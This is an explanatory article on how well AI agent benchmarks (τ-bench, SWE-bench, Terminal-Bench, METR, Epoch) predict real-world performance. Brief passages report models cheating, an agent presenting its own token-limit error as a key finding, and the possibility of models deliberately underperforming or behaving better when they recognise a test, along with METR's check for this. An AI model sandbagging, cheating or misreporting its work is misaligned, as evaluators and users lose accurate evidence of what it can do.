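Terminal-Bench 4.0 repaired 19 tasks and removed eight: two because they were saturated, two because models refused them, two because their solutions had become public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Terminal-Bench calls a task saturated when every size of model in every family of the latest generation solves it in all five trials.

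Since this release, the version number has indicated what each change means for older results.

| Number that changes | What the organisers changed | Examples | Older trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | what the agent works with | new tasks, reworded instructions, more memory | rerun |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | the grader | a less strict test, a closed loophole | regrade |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | neither | documentation, a fix to an unreliable reference solution | reuse |

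When a repair changes only the tests, regrading the agents' stored files is enough, because agents never see the tests and the change could not have affected what they did. Rewording an instruction requires new trials, since the new wording could have changed the agents' behavior. A full run costs from hundreds of dollars to nearly $10,000, so some older agents may never get new scores, and models that their developers have withdrawn can't be run again.

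To limit the cost of retesting agents, Terminal-Bench also gives each task its own version, so that in principle an agent needs new trials only on the tasks that changed. This didn't help with version 4.0 of the benchmark, which changed the time limit for every task.

Version numbers are useful only if people report them. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored, on a scale from 0 to 1, how fully well-known papers describe their own evaluations. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older, exam-style benchmarks. None of the eight fully identified the container image its agents had used. The averages are rough because one person did all the scoring in a single pass, but the missing details help explain why two papers can report different results for the same model and benchmark.

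### What was still wrong with τ-bench

τ-bench has gone through several rounds of repair. Cuadron and colleagues, who also wrote *SABER*, revised it in 2025, and Sierra's release of March 2026 included dozens more fixes. While translating the benchmark into Japanese, the team behind *J-tau* still found 6 invalid tasks among the 50 for the airline and 12 among the 114 for retail.

In one airline task, the customer wants a flight of three hours or less, but the reference answer includes a 7.5-hour flight. Three retail tasks require the agent to refuse to exchange an item for an identical one, although the policy contains no such rule. In other tasks, the customer's instruction doesn't specify a payment card, so the agent passes only if it happens to choose the card used in the reference answer.

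The team found these faults by running GLM-5.2 on every task three times and examining the tasks it failed at least twice. They would have missed any faulty task that the model passed at least twice, perhaps through lucky guesses.

On the six repaired airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 27.8% to 77.8%, or nine more successes in 18 trials. By itself, that gain would add six points to its score for the whole airline domain. But the repaired tasks were also in Japanese, and on the tasks that the team had only translated, the model's success rate fell from 95.1% to 85.4%. Its overall airline score was therefore slightly lower on the repaired Japanese benchmark than on the English one. Running the repaired tasks in English would separate the effect of the repairs from the effect of translation.

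*J-tau* also reports a much larger error in how τ-bench calculates its scores. The software treats an empty reply or a tool call it can't parse as a technical fault. It retries the trial up to three times and, if the fault persists, leaves the trial out of the average. *J-tau* counts these trials as failures, because the model produced the faulty output. The table shows scores on the original English tasks under each rule.

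| Model | Airline, original scoring | Airline, corrected | Telecom, original scoring | Telecom, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3% | 87.3% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3% | 87.3% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.3% | 74.0% | 96.5% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3% | 28.7% | 98.7% | 52.0% |

With the original scoring, the tiny Qwen3.5-4B ranked first of the eleven models on the airline tasks. With the corrected scoring, it ranked last.

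Half of the model's 150 airline trials had ended with empty replies. It scored 93.3% on the other 75, which means 70 succeeded, so counting the empty ones as failures would give about 47%. The score probably fell further, to 28.7%, because retries had given the model extra chances. The strongest models rarely produce such errors, so the flaw hardly affects comparisons between them. The small rises for GPT-5.6 Sol are probably due to chance, since counting more trials as failures can't raise a score.

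*J-tau* kept an instruction from τ-bench to write output in a structured data format, and in Japanese this leads Kimi K3 to send customers raw data instead of sentences. The team plans to remove the instruction, which will again make new scores hard to compare with old ones.

### How OpenAI dropped two benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to repair the original SWE-bench. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original, and in August 2024 it published the 500 that passed. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

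For the audit, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct repair didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.
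- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for its model. That percentage amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, an agent that lacked it could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

Some models had information that the problem descriptions didn't give. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the official fix or details of the problem's wording.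 This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much it raised their scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdraws its recommendation.

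If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass. Others have unstated requirements, which a model could meet by guessing or by remembering the original fix. The faults could therefore have raised some scores and lowered others.

Both benchmarks took their problems from the history of real software projects, where descriptions and tests were meant for colleagues who could ask each other questions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks for testing models, and it favours keeping those tasks private to prevent contamination. In the Hugging Face guide, Ghosh and colleagues object that secrecy doesn't guarantee quality. They suggest keeping the test problems private but publishing the evaluation harness, the grading method and the reasons for the design.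 That compromise would probably not have exposed the faults in SWE-bench Verified, because the engineers found them by comparing individual problem descriptions with their tests.

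## From benchmark scores to performance in real use

Suppose a shop owner reads that an agent succeeded on 80% of τ-bench's retail tasks and wants to know whether the agent could serve the shop's customers. Answering that from the score requires three inferences, each of which depends on a different assumption.

| Inference | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| It passed these tasks, so it has the ability they test. | An agent without the ability would have failed. | The tasks are meant to test rule-following, but common sense is enough to pass them. |
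| It has the ability on these tasks, so it has it on similar work. | The tasks resemble the work, in the right proportions. | The benchmark consists of puzzles that rarely come up at work. |
| It can do the work, so it will do the work. | People accept what the grader accepts, and the agent behaves as it did in the test. | A repair passes the tests, but the project's maintainers reject it. |

Many benchmark designers leave these assumptions to the reader. In Bean and colleagues' review, 46.6% of the articles included no evidence of construct validity. Outside reviewers can't always supply the missing evidence. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch AI graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, but lacked the information to judge four others.

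### Taking away the rules

One way to test the first inference is to remove something the ability depends on. τ-bench is meant to measure, among other things, whether an agent follows a company's rules, so Yao and colleagues deleted the domain policy from the agent's prompt and ran the tasks again.

| Model | Domain | With the policy | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Retail | 61.2% | 56.8% | −4.4 points |
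| GPT-4o | Airline | 33.2% | 10.8% | −22.4 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Retail | 20.0% | 14.5% | −5.5 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Airline | 10.8% | 9.6% | −1.2 points |

(The paper's main results put GPT-4o's airline score at 35.2%, not 33.2%.)

In retail, GPT-4o's score fell by the equivalent of only five tasks out of 115 when it wasn't given the shop's rules, so success on a retail task is weak evidence that an agent followed them. Yao and colleagues attribute the small drop to the retail rules being simple and close to common sense. The tools also enforce some of the rules. GPT-4o may still have read and followed the rules when it had them, but its success on these tasks could also have come from sensible guessing.

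The airline rules are harder to guess. The baggage allowance, for instance, depends on the customer's membership tier and the cabin. GPT-4o lost two-thirds of its score without the rules, so its airline successes did depend on them. The remaining 10.8% was far below the 38% that Zhu and colleagues' empty-response agent scored, presumably because an agent that doesn't know the rules grants requests it should refuse.

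GPT-3.5's score in the airline domain fell very little without the rules, but its score was already low. A small drop can mean that the tasks don't require the rules or that the agent can't use them, and distinguishing between the two requires testing a stronger model.

The newer banking domain does better on this test, because agents without the bank's documents succeeded on only about 2% of tasks. The retail result dates from 2024, and the agents that now score above 80% may rely on the policy either more or less than GPT-4o did.

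### Tasks from real terminal sessions

Terminal-Bench's contributors choose tasks they consider realistic and hard. *TerminalWorld* started instead from 80,870 recordings on asciinema, a site where developers share their terminal sessions. Filters removed recordings that were private, trivial or impossible to reproduce, leaving 9,492.

For each of these recordings, a language model wrote an instruction describing the result the developer had wanted and extracted the commands that produced it. An agent then tried to build a container in which those commands ran, and succeeded for 5,035 recordings. Finally, the agent wrote tests. All of them had to pass after the full solution, all had to fail in an untouched container, and at least one had to fail after an incomplete solution. This produced 1,530 tasks. Three of the researchers compared 150 of these tasks with the original recordings and judged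 90.7% of them faithful to what the developer was trying to do.

The team checked 200 tasks by hand and ran eight models on them with the Terminus 2 scaffold. The models scored between 49.0% and 62.5% on these tasks, compared with official scores of 57.0% to 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The ranking also changed, with GPT-5.5 falling behind Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 scored close to 83% on Terminal-Bench but only 53.5% on these tasks, while Kimi K2.6 scored 66.7% and 57.5%. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two benchmarks was only 0.20.

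That figure is too uncertain to show that the benchmarks measure different abilities. With eight models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Seven of the eight *TerminalWorld* scores lie within 8.5 points of one another, and each has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance alone could have determined much of their order. The official Terminal-Bench scores also came from different scaffolds, which may have added to the mismatch.

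*TerminalWorld* gives more direct evidence that the tasks differ. Its solutions use 1,280 distinct commands, 91% of which never appear in Terminal-Bench, although it has over six times as many tasks and would contain more commands in any case. In 55.3% of failed trials, the agent never tried a specialised tool that the reference solution used. One agent spent 56 steps assembling a DjVu file by hand, although the container had two programs for making such files. But successful agents also tended to work differently from the reference solution, sharing a median of only 21.4% of their commands with it, so not trying a tool from the reference solution doesn't by itself explain a failure.

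*TerminalWorld* isn't a random sample of terminal work either. Most of the recordings are planned demonstrations, and the filters dropped every session that used a text editor such as vim. For the hand-checked set, the team also favoured longer tasks and unusual tools.

Even a realistic collection of tasks can have the wrong proportions for a particular user. If w_j is the share of someone's work in category j and s_j is the success rate there, the expected success rate is Σ w_j s_j. The eight models averaged 87.5% on setting up environments and 39.3% on debugging and testing. A team whose work is 80% setup and 20% debugging and testing could expect a success rate of 77.9%, which would fall to 48.9% if the shares were reversed.

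### Wrong in the same way every time

Unlike a benchmark task, a new bug at work may have no test, so the person in charge sees only that the agent has submitted a repair. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured how misleading such a submission can be by running four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks with five failed patches | Share of failed runs from those tasks |
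|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

Mehta uses the term *silent semantic failure* for cases where an agent submits a patch on all five runs of a task and none of them passes. Nothing crashes and no patch is empty, so the job looks done. Running the agent again doesn't expose the problem, and five similar patches might even make the result seem more trustworthy. Gemini submitted patches least often but solved more tasks than GPT-5, partly because it more often submitted nothing when it failed.

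Some of these failures may be due to faults in the benchmark. Eight of the 50 tasks were not solved by any model on any run, which Mehta attributes to bug reports that are easy to misread. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a rate that would also give about eight tasks in 50. Mehta also argues that agents repeat the same misreading, on the evidence that the five failed patches for one task were much more alike than patches for different tasks. But patches for the same bug edit the same code, so they would be fairly similar even if the agent had misread the bug report in different ways.

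Asking the agent to be more careful hardly helped. GPT-5 succeeded in 44.4% of runs normally, 46.0% when it first had to explain its understanding of the bug, and 44.0% when it first had to write a failing test.

In another experiment, Mehta applied the official fix before the agent started and then gave the agent the old bug report. The right response was to leave the code alone, but the four models edited it in 60% to 90% of runs. SWE-bench's success rate can't measure how often models make such unnecessary edits because every task contains a real bug.

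### What maintainers accept

Software projects also judge patches by more than whether they pass the tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code, to review 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

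The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% would count as 50%. On average, the approval rate was 34.9 points below the automated test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

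Some rejections were only about style or the project's conventions. In others, the patch broke other code or didn't fix the bug, so its passing test result was wrong.

The comparison was unfair to the agents because each had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. But it also favored the agents, because the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally require. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller today.

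The study also contains evidence in favour of benchmarks. Maintainers approved more of the newer models' work, and those models also did better on the tests, so the test score predicted the direction of progress even though it overstated the level of performance. The test score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the approval rate, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level and shrank when METR included only the models that had led the field when they were released.

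A model can score well on a benchmark and still offer little practical benefit. In early 2025, when leading models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. If many patches that pass the tests still need rework, that would help explain the slowdown.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, translates scores into human working time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the set (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that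 require judgement than at coding.

A time horizon of 20 hours would not mean that a model could do 20 hours of any employee's work. The model would fail half the tasks of that length, and success on tasks that a program can check may not carry over to other work. In one of METR's judgement tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

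The human times are uncertain. In the January 2026 version, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results under different assumptions about these times. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 20 hours could mean anything from about 9 to 46 hours. The trend is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of which jobs they can take over.

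Epoch AI tested the last inference on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks they regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Six models attempted 11 of these tasks, and Epoch graded the results by the rubrics it would apply to an employee. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

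The 65% is not a success rate, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Under pass/fail grading, the models would have scored close to zero. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low token limit that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who noticed the mistake could fix the limit quickly.

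In November, Epoch ran the test with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

The index still helped predict which models would do best. In October, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on it and Fable 5.1 was close behind, and these two also led on Epoch's own tasks. Data on six models from one small research organisation is too limited to establish how strong this relationship is. Epoch has also removed a simple chart-making task from the set, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try and the staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the average score low, as happens when benchmark designers select for difficulty.

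### Whether an agent behaves differently in a test

These comparisons rely on agents behaving in tests as they do in real use. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability by failing on purpose, or follow rules more carefully than usual.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) considers whether OpenAI's GPT-5 fails deliberately. METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident in this conclusion. The AI system's review also detected many cases of cheating.

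This evidence comes from one model from 2025, and the method would not detect intentions that a model left out of its written reasoning. It also doesn't show whether GPT-5 followed rules more carefully in tests than in real use. Evaluators could measure that by giving an agent matched tasks with and without signs of a test and comparing how often it breaks the rules. Public benchmarks are poorly suited to this comparison because an agent that has memorized τ-bench's shop could recognise it.

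### Costs that a success rate leaves out

An agent that wrongly refuses an exchange and one that refunds the wrong customer both get a reward of 0 in τ-bench. The first mistake may cost an apology, and the second costs money and may be hard to reverse. How much a failure matters also depends on whether anyone catches it. A simple model of an agent's value per task is

sV − c − (1 − s) · [dR + (1 − d)H],

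where s is the success rate, V the value of a completed task, c the cost of checking the work, d the share of failures that checking catches, R the cost of repairing a failure that someone catches, and H the harm from one that nobody catches. In this invented example, V is $10, c is $2, R is $10 and H is $100.

| Success rate | Failures caught | Value per task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | −$5.00 |
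| 80% | 90% | $2.20 |
| 70% | 95% | $0.65 |

Two agents have the same success rate, but one has a positive net value and the other a negative one. A third agent fails more often than the first but is worth more because its failures are more visible. Silent failures like those Mehta found lower d, while submitting nothing when stuck raises it.

Checking everything more thoroughly also raises d, but it raises c. Epoch's staff would have had to evaluate each piece of work and correct its mistakes, which can take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

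The formula also omits the cost of running the agent, a disproportionate share of which goes to failed attempts. In *TerminalWorld*, failed attempts used 3.3 times as many tokens as successful ones and accounted for 63% of the cost, although they were 43% of attempts.
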